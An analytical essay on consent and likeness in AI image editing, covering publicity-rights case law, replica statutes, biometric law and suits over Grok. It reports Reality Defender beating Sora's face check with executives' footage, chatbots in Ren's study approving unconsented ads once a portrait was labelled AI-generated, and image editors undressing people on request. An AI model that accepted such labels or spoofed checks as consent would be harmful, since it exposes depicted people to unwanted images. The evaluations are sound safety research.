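Tort cases usually begin after the harm is done. Braun discovered her picture in November 1977, and the appeal court was still deciding her damages in March 1984. Four years after the sheet advertisements appeared, Levy was deciding which of Russell's claims could go ahead. Daniel ruled on the Colorado mailers almost two years after people received them, long after the elections. Courts can order someone to stop using a picture, but only after the person in it finds out that it is being used.

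Tort law is hard to copy directly into an image model's filter because several elements of defamation, such as whether anyone believed the picture, can't yet be determined when the user makes the request.

Some newer laws can apply before the person depicted learns that a picture exists. Minnesota, for example, has banned "nudification" technology itself, so a woman there doesn't have to wait until someone tells her he has seen her picture. xAI asked a federal court to block the ban. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge refused, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state.

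## The right of publicity and the claims of public figures

Fame can weaken or strengthen a depicted person's claim, depending on the complaint. A politician has to tolerate mockery that a shop assistant could fairly resent. An actor, however, can object that he wasn't paid for the use of his face, which has a market value that a shop assistant's lacks. The right of publicity, a legal right to control certain uses of one's name or likeness, developed mostly in response to complaints like the actor's, so a developer who borrows from it can easily overlook harm to people who aren't famous.

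### From baseball cards to a robot in a wig

In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), two chewing-gum companies fought over photographs of baseball players. Haelan had contracts that gave it the exclusive right to use certain players' pictures to sell gum, and Topps used pictures of some of the same players. Topps argued that the contracts merely stopped the players from suing Haelan. It said a player's only right in his picture was the right not to have his feelings hurt, which he couldn't transfer to a gum company.

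A majority of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that people also have a "right of publicity", which they can grant exclusively to one company. He thought it common knowledge that many actors and ballplayers, "far from having their feelings bruised" by appearing in advertisements, would feel deprived if the payments stopped. The dispute was between the two companies, so the ruling let one business enforce a right to use other people's faces.

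According to Post and Rothman's *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), the US Supreme Court has explicitly considered the right only once. The case concerned Hugo Zacchini, who was shot from a cannon into a net some 200 feet away in an act that lasted about 15 seconds. A television station filmed the entire act at an Ohio fair against his wishes and broadcast it on the nightly news. Ohio's highest court sided with the station because the press may report matters of public interest. In 1977 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, reasoning that people who can watch the act free at home will be less willing to pay to see it at the fair.

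That reasoning is close to copyright and has little to do with anyone's face. But Zacchini had won against a news programme, which normally gets the strongest free-speech protection, and lawyers cited his case in disputes that involved no performance. Post and Rothman found about 18 published decisions on the right of publicity from the 1970s and 112 from the 2010s.

The right also came to cover more than names and faces. In White v. Samsung (1992), the Ninth Circuit let Vanna White, hostess of the game show Wheel of Fortune, sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board. The robot evoked White without reproducing her features. The same court had already allowed claims over a singer who sounded like Bette Midler and a red car associated with a racing driver. An image model could still produce a picture like Samsung's even if its developer blocked a star's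 name and filtered out her face.

### When a likeness becomes a new work

A right this broad threatens artists as well as advertisers. The California Supreme Court tried to limit it in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Gary Saderup, who had drawn celebrities in charcoal for more than 25 years, sold prints and T-shirts with his drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act whose members had died. Comedy III, which owned the rights to the act, sued him under a state law that protects a dead person's likeness if it had commercial value when they died.

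The court accepted that the First Amendment protects pictures made for profit, even on T-shirts. It then asked whether Saderup had added "significant creative elements", so that his work was more than "a mere celebrity likeness or imitation". Lawyers call this the transformative-use test, because the court adapted it from a similar question in copyright law. The court decided he hadn't added enough, so he owed Comedy III his $75,000 in profits and $150,000 in legal fees. The *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* quote another version of the test, which distinguishes a likeness that is one of the "raw materials" of an original work from one that is its "very sum and substance".

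Two years later, the same court reached the opposite result in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter objected to comic books featuring the "Autumn Brothers", whom *California Further Defines Transformative Use* (Moore, 2003) describes as "villainous half-worms". The artists had changed the brothers' names and bodies and put them in a new story. The court thought this was plainly transformative, and a fan who wanted a picture of the Winters was unlikely to buy the comics instead.

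In Hart v. Electronic Arts (2013), Ryan Hart, a former college quarterback, sued over a football video game that included a player modelled on him. The Third Circuit focused on how much the game had changed Hart's likeness and gave little weight to the creativity of the game as a whole. The digital player looked like Hart and played college football, as he had. Users could alter the player's appearance, but the majority thought a company shouldn't escape liability just by offering that option. One judge dissented because he would have considered the whole game.

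Courts still disagree about which approach is right, and a commentator quoted by Post and Rothman compared this area of law to a "dumpster fire". The Sixth Circuit protected a print of Tiger Woods winning a golf tournament, although the artist had drawn Woods as realistically as Saderup drew the Stooges. Missouri's highest court, which uses a different test, let the hockey player Tony Twist sue over a comic-book character named "Tony Twistelli" because it thought the name was mainly a ploy to sell comics.

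### The clown and the actor

A drawing of a serving politician as a clown would pass any version of the transformative-use test. The artist has changed how the politician looks to make fun of him, and nobody would buy the drawing as a substitute for his official portrait.

A realistic edit of an actor is harder to judge. Suppose a user uploads a publicity photograph and asks for a picture of the actor leaning on a motorcycle in the desert. A judge who considered the whole image might find enough creativity in the new scene to protect it, but one who followed Hart would see the actor's exact likeness, posed as in a publicity picture, and would probably side with him if the user sold the result as a poster. In states that limit the right to commercial uses, the actor couldn't sue a fan who kept the picture as phone wallpaper.

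A developer might like this test because a model can roughly apply it by comparing the two pictures, without knowing who will see the result. But a grotesque portrait passes the test, while a flattering, lifelike one fails. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the actor's income, since the grotesque version won't compete with his posters. It makes much less sense for people who don't sell their image, because an office worker has more reason to complain about a colleague's picture of her as a half-worm than about one of her on a motorcycle.

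### Cruel parody

The Supreme Court gave its strongest protection to cruel depictions of public figures in Hustler v. Falwell (1988). Hustler had printed a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a prominent evangelical preacher, supposedly recalled having sex with his mother. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because it didn't think readers would take the story as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure can't win damages for the distress a parody causes unless the parody contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The justices feared that if jurors could punish whatever they found outrageous, they would punish satirists they disagreed with. They also pointed to the long history of hurtful political cartoons.

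In the Stooges case, the California Supreme Court repeated two reasons from libel law for treating public figures differently. Public figures have better access to the media, so they can answer what people say about them, and they have usually chosen a public life that invites comment. The court warned that a broad right of publicity would let celebrities suppress unflattering commentary that they couldn't stop by suing for libel.

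Those reasons don't cover everyone who is widely recognised. A teenager whose embarrassing video spreads online didn't choose to be famous and has no press office. The reasons also justify commenting on public figures, not every use of their faces. Hustler was mocking Falwell's claim to moral authority, but a realistic sexual picture of an actress usually makes no point about her.

Courts have sometimes made a similar distinction. The wrestler Hulk Hogan won a $115 million verdict against the news site Gawker, which had published a video of him having sex with a friend's wife. The Florida court held that the explicit footage served no legitimate public interest, even though Hogan was famous. Post and Rothman find such cases hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's usual protection for offensive speech. The video was genuine, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat a fake.

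Drama about real people gets strong legal protection too. In De Havilland v. FX (2018), the actress Olivia de Havilland sued over a television series in which another actress played her. A California appeal court rejected both her publicity claim and her claim that the series had portrayed her falsely. It reasoned that no one, famous or unknown, owns history or may veto a dramatist's account of it. But in 2017 a New York court had allowed a claim over another docudrama to proceed, so this protection isn't settled everywhere.

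The ruling is less useful to someone who wants to put de Havilland's own face in a new scene. Viewers of the series could see that another actress was playing her, but people who see a realistic AI image might think it is a photograph of de Havilland herself.

### Four interests under one name

Post and Rothman think courts contradict each other partly because they use one right to protect four different interests.

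| Interest | What the person objects to | Example | Who can claim it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Someone copied an act the person created | Zacchini's flight from the cannon | Performers and athletes |
| Commercial value | Someone used the person's identity to sell things | Johnny Carson's suit against "Here's Johnny" portable toilets | Mostly celebrities, but anyone an advertiser uses |
| Control | Someone used the person's identity without permission, whatever the effect | Twitter users who found themselves in an online trading game | Anyone |
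| Dignity | Someone used the person's identity in a highly offensive way | People whose arrest photographs a website posted, then offered to remove for a fee | Anyone |

One picture can affect several of these interests, just as an imitated voice can. The singer Tom Waits sued over a snack advertisement that used a voice like his. He had lost a fee, and he also felt humiliated that people would think he had broken his strict policy against singing in advertisements.

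Defenders of a consent-based design mainly want to protect people's control over their own likenesses. Haemmerli made a similar argument in the Duke Law Journal in 1999, grounding the right of publicity in personal autonomy instead of money. She thought this would give the right more weight against free speech. Post and Rothman, however, think a right of control could vastly restrict what people may say about each other, and they would confine it to advertising and merchandise.

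The dignity interest is closer to a harm-based design. Post and Rothman note that a use of someone's identity can be highly offensive even if it isn't defamatory, reveals nothing private and creates no false impression. The picture of the colleague in a swimsuit fits that description well, and she has no good claim under the older torts. But if the picture were part of public debate, Post and Rothman would still require her to show that someone deliberately misled people about her part in it. They would also keep the reasonable-person standard, which might not help the woman whose headscarf a user removed in an image.

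A developer's policy based only on commercial value would protect neither woman. It might block realistic pictures of any actor whose agent could otherwise sell them, and include a list of famous names. It would block the picture of the actor on the motorcycle but allow those showing the swimsuit, the headscarf and the fake arrest, because nobody would have paid the people in them to pose. It would mostly protect people who already have agents and lawyers.

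Judges have sometimes made the same choice openly. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, claimed that the makers of a film had based a character on his life. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit rejected his publicity claim after applying strict scrutiny, the strictest constitutional test for restrictions on speech. To avoid contradicting its earlier rulings for athletes, the court limited this approach to people who hadn't already given their identity commercial value. Because Sarver had never made money from his identity, his claim was weaker than a celebrity's would have been.

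### Ordinary people whose faces sell things

An ordinary person's likeness can be worth money to an advertiser, as the judge accepted in Fraley v. Facebook (2011). Facebook had turned its users' activity into advertisements called Sponsored Stories without asking permission. If a user clicked "Like" on a brand, their friends might see an advertisement with that user's name and picture. The users argued that a friend's recommendation was worth more than an ordinary advertisement and that they could measure the difference by Facebook's additional profit, and the judge let their claim go ahead.

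Christine Dancel made a similar complaint against Groupon, which sells discount vouchers. She alleged that it had collected people's Instagram photographs and displayed them beside its offers, as if the people shown were customers or endorsed the deals. Courts refused to let her sue on behalf of everyone affected, and few people will sue alone over one small picture.

California passed its publicity statute in 1971 to protect ordinary people whose faces had no market value. The law let them recover a fixed sum, now $750 for each violation, without proving that they had lost money. Celebrities have since often used the same law to protect the value of their fame.

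Both Fraley and the statute depend on somebody selling or promoting something. A user who generates an image of a colleague in a swimsuit to amuse the office isn't selling anything, so the colleague can't easily use either.

### Laws on digital replicas

Some newer laws deal specifically with digital replicas, realistic computer-made imitations of a person's face or voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives every individual a right in their voice and likeness. It exempts news, criticism, satire, parody and some other uses, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. The act also lets record companies enforce the rights of musicians under contract to them, much as Haelan could enforce the ballplayers' rights.

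California and New York have concentrated on performers. Both states refuse to enforce certain vague contracts that would let a studio replace a living performer's work with a replica, if no lawyer or union negotiated for the performer. California also requires the heirs' consent before anyone uses a replica of a dead celebrity in a film or sound recording, for 70 years after the death, with exceptions that include satire and documentaries. New York protects dead performers for 40 years. These rules help a film extra whom a studio wants to scan, but they do little for people who aren't performers, such as a schoolgirl or an office worker.

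The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would give everyone in the country an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it on 18 June. Websites would have to remove unauthorised replicas, and people who thought a site had wrongly removed their work could file a counter-notice. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries. Its main sponsor, Senator Chris Coons, says it targets "highly realistic" replicas, so cartoons should fall outside it even without the parody exemption.

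On 21 November, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, published an essay urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The bill's other supporters include TikTok, YouTube and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which collected more than 16,000 signatures.

The right would belong to everyone, but the committee gave famous people slightly more protection by adopting an amendment that limits liability when a replica coincidentally resembles someone who isn't famous. That seems sensible, because image models constantly generate new faces, and some will look like a real person whom neither the user nor the developer has heard of. But the amendment disadvantages private people, who may find it hard to prove that a resemblance was deliberate.

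Free-speech groups object mainly to the removal system. A website that didn't make a good-faith effort to take replicas down could owe up to $750,000 for each one. NetChoice, a technology trade group, says this gives sites a financial reason to remove lawful material too. If a politician complained about an embarrassing but lawful parody, deleting it would often be cheaper. In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) objects that the bill adds "another layer of internet censorship" instead of aiming at the real privacy harms. Four senators on the committee also had reservations, mostly about speech, but let the bill go forward.

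Trendacosta's objection has some force, because the bill treats a likeness as property, which critics also disliked in Denmark's plan. But the bill would at least give the colleague in a swimsuit a claim that doesn't depend on what her face is worth or how offensive a jury finds the edit. It would do more for someone like her than the right that began with Haelan, if she found the picture and could identify who posted it.

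### Three rules a developer might choose

An opt-out for famous people, like the one OpenAI introduced in 2025, mostly benefits celebrities who have staff to use it. If it covered every kind of image, a politician could use it to stop people from drawing him as a clown. A developer could reduce the damage to satire by applying the opt-out only to realistic images.

A ban on images of all real people would treat everyone alike and would help private people most, because it would protect them even if they didn't know about the tool. It would also benefit politicians by shielding them from mockery. It would hurt cartoonists, teachers who want pictures of historical events, and the many users who want to restore a grandparent's portrait or remove a stranger from a holiday photograph.

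Adding a satire exception to either rule would allow the clown drawing again. Satirists and their audiences would gain, and public figures would lose a veto they probably shouldn't have. But a user could claim that a humiliating picture of a colleague was satire. To prevent that, a developer could limit the exception to pictures that comment on a person's public role. A mayor would then have to accept jokes about her budget but could still object to a picture that mocked her teenage son.

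This limit again raises the question of who counts as a public figure, but the developer doesn't have to sort everyone into two permanent groups. American libel law recognises people who are public figures only in connection with a particular controversy. Users will often mention the controversy in their request, and if they don't, the model can ask what the picture is about.

A satire exception doesn't need to cover realistic sexual images or convincing pictures of events that never happened, even when they depict the most powerful people. Falwell lost partly because nobody believed the parody, so his case offers little support for pictures designed to be believed. If the former partner from the fake arrest request ran for the school board, the user could fairly draw him as a clown. But a realistic picture of him in handcuffs would still falsely suggest he had been arrested, and voters might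 now believe it as well as his landlord.

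## Whether a system can tell who has consented, and what its errors cost

To honour consent, a developer has to find out who is in a picture and what that person has agreed to. The developer can rarely tell either from the upload, because a user with permission and a user without it may send the same photograph and prompt.

In DiResta, Klonick and colleagues' podcast *Consent in the Age of AI* (2026), Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, separates the problem of detecting a fake picture from that of identifying the person it shows. Researchers usually work on the first, which doesn't help a woman who wants to know whether a picture shows her. Face recognition might help, since it scores how similar a new face is to each face in a stored set. But Redmiles says researchers have hardly tested it on generated pictures, whose pixel patterns differ from those of photographs.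 The software's judgments would also have to match those of human viewers, who disagree among themselves.

Legal guidance on sexual images in England and Wales and in the United States doesn't say how similar a picture must be to a person, which features count, or whether software has to reach the same verdict as a human investigator, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026). In one study the paper cites, software matched synthetic faces to real people whose photographs had helped train face recognition systems. Human reviewers who checked the matches found that some of the pictures contained no visible face, and they disagreed about whether others looked alike.

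### Five kinds of evidence

A user can easily lie about having consent, and even an honest user may be wrong, for instance if he assumes his girlfriend wouldn't mind. Redmiles thinks websites can reasonably believe people who ask them to remove pictures of themselves, although activists have abused such systems to take down sex workers' own material. But a website can restore a picture it removed by mistake, while a developer can't take back a sexual picture the user has already saved.

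**A live face check** asks the depicted person to appear on camera, as Sora did when people enrolled. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, reports that the company Reality Defender got past Sora's check within 24 hours by impersonating chief executives and entertainers with footage from earnings calls and interviews. Its researchers succeeded with every person they tried. Reality Defender specialises in detecting deepfakes, so it has an interest in such results. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system and that it was strengthening its protections. A classmate would probably find the check harder to fool than a security company did, but a former partner may have hours of video to work from. A face check also can't detect whether someone behind the camera is telling the person to agree.

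A stored permission can carry conditions. According to 9to5Mac, Sora users could write their own limits, such as a ban on videos with political commentary. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose that software agents check each request against such conditions, and work out an example for music. But people give permission before they know what others will make. Pistilli and Trevelin's *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that consent usually covers the data a company collects about someone, not what it later generates about them. The boxer Jake Paul let other people use his likeness in Sora. Scientific American reported that viral videos then showed him giving make-up tutorials and robbing a shop, and that he threatened legal action about a week after the app's launch.

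**A signed release** can be detailed, but an image model can't tell whether the right person signed it. The forged form in LaJuan Wood's case fooled a magazine with an editorial staff, and a user with a good image editor could now probably produce a convincing signature in a minute. To verify a release, a developer would need to contact the person it names independently, which turns the release into a stored permission.

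**A register of people who object** puts the burden on them to sign up, because the system goes ahead unless it finds a match. To cover uploaded photographs, the register would have to list faces as well as names, and the system would have to check every face in every upload against it. Airport checks are easier because, as Kate Klonick says in the same podcast, they compare a traveller with the people booked on a flight. A register with millions of entries would contain many lookalikes. If an editor handled a billion faces a week and wrongly matched only one in 10,000, it would refuse 100,000 edits a week because of people who weren't in the picture. Like Meta's opt-out, the register would also miss people who didn't know about it.

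### Keeping a face on file in order to leave it alone

Someone who doesn't want an AI company to use her face would have to give the company an image of it, or at least a numerical template. Laws restrict the collection of biometric data like this, which can identify a person by their body.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) covers scans of face geometry but not ordinary photographs. A company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get their written authorisation. People can sue if it doesn't.

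The Ninth Circuit held in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) that the act also protects people who have never dealt with the company. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook turned each face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared it with templates of the uploader's friends to suggest whom to tag. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to require consent from total strangers. The appeal judges disagreed, because the act refers to "a person's or a customer's" data. Zellmer still lost because the judges found that nobody could identify a person from a face signature and that Facebook deleted each one almost at once, so the signatures didn't count as biometric identifiers.

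On that reasoning, a developer could probably run a register in Illinois. People who objected would give written consent for the developer to store their face templates, and the system would scan everyone else's face briefly and discard the result. But the law professor Eric Goldman notes in his blog post *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024) that the Ninth Circuit isn't the leading authority on an Illinois statute. The act also requires companies to destroy a template within three years of the person's last interaction with them, so an objection that should last for life could lapse unless the person kept renewing it.

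Later cases are less favourable to developers. In February 2026 a federal judge let Illinois graduates sue as a class over a photography company's alleged use of face recognition to find every picture of each graduate, according to Mealey's *Illinois Graduate Class Certified In BIPA Case Against Ceremony Photographer* (2026). A register would search photographs for particular people in a similar way. In June another judge allowed a claim over a virtual make-up tool to proceed because the customer had plausibly alleged that its face scans could identify people, as Wood reports in *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit* (2026).

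Makers of image generators also face lawsuits. One suit alleges that Meta's models can extract biometric information from faces in pictures users submit, according to a law firm's press release in the Orange Leader. Another concerns photo editing in Google's Gemini. The plaintiff in that case uploaded a picture of himself, according to Cities 92.9, so it may not help people in Zellmer's position.

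European law looks less favourable to a register. The General Data Protection Regulation doesn't automatically treat photographs as biometric data, but it generally forbids companies from processing biometric data to identify someone unless that person explicitly consents or another exception applies. People who join a register can consent, but the other people in uploaded photographs haven't. The European Data Protection Board's guidance on video cameras discusses a similar case, in which a hotel wants to recognise VIPs who have agreed to be identified. The board says the hotel also needs consent from all the other guests whose faces it scans. If regulators applied the same reasoning to an image editor, the developer would need consent from everyone in a photograph before checking whether any of them had objected.

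A developer could avoid most of this by registering photographs instead of faces. Software can turn a picture into a hash, a short code that also matches slightly altered copies. Inside Privacy reports that in 2024 an Illinois federal court dismissed a claim over hashes that X used to scan for nudity, because the plaintiff hadn't alleged that the hashes identified the people shown. A woman could register the twenty pictures on her public profile without giving anyone a face template, but the system would miss a photograph that a colleague took of her at the office party.

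### How well current systems follow a consent record

Ren (*Consent as Continuing Governance*, 2026) tested whether five chatbots, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot, could apply a record of what a depicted person had agreed to. All the pictures showed Ren. A fictional company asked to use them in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. Some requests came with a record that the person had agreed, refused, withdrawn permission or agreed only to the other use. Others came with no record, or with only the company's claim that the person had agreed verbally.

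When Ren also stated a policy that every use needed valid consent for that purpose, the chatbots allowed all 60 authorised uses and none of the 300 others in the main English test. In runs with missing records or verbal claims of consent, ChatGPT asked for verification 23 out of 24 times, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi usually refused outright. Both responses protect the depicted person, but an honest user who is asked for verification also learns what to do next.

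Without the policy, the chatbots wrote the company's advertising material in 12 of 75 runs that lacked valid consent. ChatGPT wrote nine of these, each with a warning about the licence that wouldn't stop anyone from using the advertisement. None of the chatbots wrote the material when the person had refused or withdrawn permission.

The most worrying errors came from labels saying that a picture was AI-generated. Ren gave the chatbots a portrait that ChatGPT had generated from a photograph of Ren, with no record of consent, and restored the policy. When a note said that the picture was AI-generated, the chatbots allowed the advertisement in 5 of 15 runs, and when the note added that the company owned the copyright, they allowed it in 8 of 15. In every case they reasoned that an AI-generated picture didn't show a real person. The same kinds of note never led them to approve the original photograph.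 A user might therefore be able to weaken a consent rule by generating a likeness first and then asking to edit it, and the labels that developers add to protect viewers could make this easier.

Ren's study shows that these errors happen but not how common they are, because it used one person's likeness and ran each combination only three times. The chatbots also made decisions about pictures without editing any. Ren typed the consent records into the requests, so a company that typed a false record would presumably have got its advertisement approved.

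Tests of image editors have mostly measured whether they produce sexual pictures at all. Mai and colleagues cite a test in which 70% of 155 face-swapping services complied with requests for nude images. In June 2026 AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image editors on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and seven undressed the woman in the test picture, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The woman was AI-generated to avoid undressing a real person, so the test couldn't show whether the editors treat pictures of real people differently.

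Much less is known about wrongful refusals. Cheng and colleagues' *OVERT* (2025) tests whether image generators refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and has separate categories for individual and public privacy. *SafeEditor* (2025) reports that OVERT contains 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones. But these are written prompts with no uploaded photograph. In Ren's study, the chatbots wrongly held up 2 of 174 authorised uses, both because of Claude's questions about whose likeness an AI-generated portrait showed or whether the permission covered it. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often image editors refuse to edit photographs of people who have validly consented.

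### Weighing the two errors

A system that is unsure about consent can make two mistakes. It can make a picture of someone who didn't agree, or refuse one that the depicted person wanted. Let *p* be the chance that the depicted person has not consented, *L* the loss to that person if the system complies anyway, and *B* the benefit of an edit that does have consent. Complying is better on average only if

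(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*

Equivalently, *B* must exceed *L* multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). The calculation does not count a user's enjoyment of a picture made without consent as a benefit.

The Grok sample gives a rough value for *p*. Fontana and colleagues had one person review the wording of the 1,526 sexualising requests that Grok granted. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in 57 of them and wrote about somebody else in the other 1,469. If everyone depicted in the first group had consented and nobody in the second had, *p* would be 1,469 divided by 1,526, or about 0.963. Complying would then be better only if the benefit of a consented picture were at least about 26 times the loss from one made without consent, which is very hard to believe given what victims report.

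The figure of 26 could be far off, however, because phrasing is only a proxy for consent. A user may ask for a picture of a friend who has agreed to it, or may pretend to be the woman in the photograph. If one in ten of the people described in the third person had agreed, the multiplier would fall to about 6.5. If half of the users who claimed to be the person shown were lying, it would rise to about 53. The sample also contains only public requests that Grok granted. Someone who wants a revealing picture of herself may well prefer a private app, so *p* could be lower on private apps.

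Better evidence about consent would change the result much more. Suppose the system made users tick a box to confirm consent, and everyone who had consent ticked it, but so did 80% of those who didn't. The multiplier would fall only from 26 to about 21, because a ticked box is weak evidence when most of the people ticking it have a reason to lie. If the system instead required a live face check that everyone with consent passed and that wrongly let through 1% of the others, the benefit would need to be only about a quarter of the loss. Real checks will do worse than this, as Reality Defender showed.

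The result is different for the stranger in the holiday photograph. The user almost certainly hasn't asked her, so *p* might be 0.99, higher than for the people in the Grok sample, which makes the multiplier 99. But erasing her would barely harm her. If her loss is a thousandth of the user's benefit, then 99 times her loss is still only about a tenth of that benefit, and the system should comply. A rule based only on the chance of consent would refuse this edit before it refused the sexual ones.

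If the user has definitely not asked her, *p* is 1 and the left side of the sum is zero, so even a trivial loss would rule out the edit. This is because the sum ignores the benefits of edits made without consent. Ignoring them makes sense for sexual pictures, where the user's enjoyment is part of what the victim objects to, but there is nothing wrong with enjoying a tidier beach photograph. For harmless edits it is more reasonable to count the benefit whether or not she consented, which makes complying better if *B* exceeds *pL*.

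Developers also have to average the loss over everyone who might be in the picture. Suppose that removing a headscarf from a picture would cause 99 women out of 100 to lose one unit each, but would put the last in danger and cause her to lose 1,000. The average loss is about 11 units, so a developer who considered only a typical woman's reaction would underestimate it by a factor of about 11.

### When the benefit shouldn't count

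A woman whom strangers had digitally undressed with Grok could accept all these figures and still object that nobody should weigh her humiliation against other people's enjoyment. The benefit of a picture made with consent also includes the pleasure of everyone who sees it. If swimwear models with millions of followers started using the tool, *B* might grow large enough to justify complying, although nothing would have improved for the women who never agreed.

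A threshold rule answers this objection. The developer decides which results are severe, and the system produces those only when it has good evidence that the depicted person agreed, however large the benefit to others. The sum applies only to other results. Severe results could include sexual pictures, edits that make a real person's clothing more revealing, the removal of religious dress, and realistic pictures of arrests or crimes that never happened. Sexual pictures of children would remain forbidden regardless of consent.

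A ticked box wouldn't be enough evidence of consent for these edits. The depicted person would have to pass a live check and approve the kind of edit. This would inconvenience swimwear models and film actors who wanted such pictures, but it would help spare other people from unwanted ones. The rule wouldn't apply to the holiday photograph or the grandparent's portrait. The model would still weigh harms against benefits for those, and would normally allow them.

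One objection is that requiring consent still gambles with the people depicted, because no check is perfect. Even with an error rate of 1%, about 15 of the 1,469 third-person requests in the Grok sample would get through. But making occasional mistakes after demanding the best evidence available is different from going ahead without evidence because others will benefit. A hospital that requires consent for surgery will sometimes rely on a mistaken form, but it doesn't skip the form when an operation would help enough other people.

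Users can approach a severe result in small steps, so the system should compare each new picture with the photograph the user first uploaded, not just with the previous version. Another precaution, drawn from Ren's chatbots, is to state explicitly that the policy covers AI-generated likenesses of real people.

### Telling private people from public ones

Many proposed rules give public figures less protection from mockery or more control over commercial uses, so the system has to know who is a public figure. Fontana and colleagues' study suggests that this is difficult even for people. Two annotators independently assigned public roles, such as celebrity, politician, content creator or private individual, to 200 people depicted in the Grok images. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.441, compared with 0.913 for apparent gender. Given this disagreement, the AI model's 52% accuracy on public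 roles is less surprising.

A simple division into public and private might produce fewer errors than the several roles the model had to choose among. But the annotators most often disagreed about whether someone was a private individual, a content creator or a maker of adult content, and many of the model's mistakes also involved private individuals. A woman with 900 followers and a confident pose can look like an influencer. If the rule gives influencers less protection, that error exposes her to pictures she should have been able to prevent. A system that treats every doubtful case as private will refuse some fair jokes about people who have sought attention.

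Fontana and colleagues observe that determining a person's public role often requires information from outside the image, such as web search results. An image editor could run a search, but it would then be investigating the depicted person to decide how much privacy she deserves. It might also investigate the wrong person. In two of Ren's runs, Gemini misidentified the person in the portrait as an unrelated public figure.

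The threshold rule avoids part of this problem because its severe classes don't depend on fame. A sexual picture would need the approval of the person it shows, whether she is an actress or an office worker. For less severe pictures, a developer could relax the rules only for people who hold or are seeking public office, since that is easier to check than fame. The user would name the politician, and the system would compare the upload with official portraits. That means scanning a face, which in Europe might again need the consent of the person in the photograph. For a cartoon of a politician as a clown, the developer could reasonably skip the check and rely on the user's word, because the harm would usually be small even if the user had lied and the cartoon showed a colleague.

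## What developers owe depicted people in law

A developer may know how to protect depicted people but decide that refusing requests would drive away too many customers. People shown in Grok's pictures are now asking courts to make xAI pay for what its model produced, which would give it a financial reason to refuse. xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, blames its users. That month it sued one of them over child sexual abuse material made with Grok, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported.

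On X, one group of companies trained the model, ran the account that posted the pictures and owned the site where they appeared. Usually these are separate parties: an app maker may rent or copy someone else's model, and the user may send the pictures through a third company's messaging service. A rule about who must act therefore has to work when no single company controls the whole process.

### Claims against the maker of the model

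The suits rely on several legal theories, most of them older than image models.

| Theory | Who has used it | What the plaintiff must usually show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Teenagers from Tennessee and two other women | The company could reasonably have made a safer product, and its failure to do so caused the injury | Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and most such cases involve bodily injury |
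| Public nuisance | The same five plaintiffs | The company unreasonably interfered with a right everyone shares | Each picture mainly injures one person |
| Emotional distress | Ashley St. Clair | Outrageous conduct caused severe distress | A user, not the company, chose her as the target |
| Consumer protection | City of Baltimore | The company traded unfairly or deceptively | The people depicted may not be its customers |
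| Misuse of private information | Jess Asato, a British MP | She could reasonably expect privacy, and her interest outweighs free expression | The model invented the body in the picture |

Defective design claims suit depicted people well because product law has long protected people who never used the product. In Elmore v. American Motors (1969), a car went out of control, allegedly because of a faulty drive shaft, and hit another car. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers because buyers can inspect a car before driving it. A woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image editor is in much the same position as the people in the other car.

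She would still have to show that a safer design was possible. For sexual pictures, she could point to the Reuters tests, in which rival chatbots refused the same or nearly the same requests that Grok granted. She could also point out that X sharply reduced the share of revealing pictures within two weeks of the surge. Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026), written by the teenagers' lawyers, alleges that xAI refused to use precautions against child abuse material that every other major AI company had adopted.

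xAI could answer that its rivals weren't always so careful. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report, says that Google and OpenAI also updated their tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. By July 2026 both companies' chatbots refused such a request when NPR tried it. For a fake arrest or a removed headscarf, plaintiffs would find it harder to show what a reasonable developer does, because hardly anyone has tested how the main systems handle those edits.

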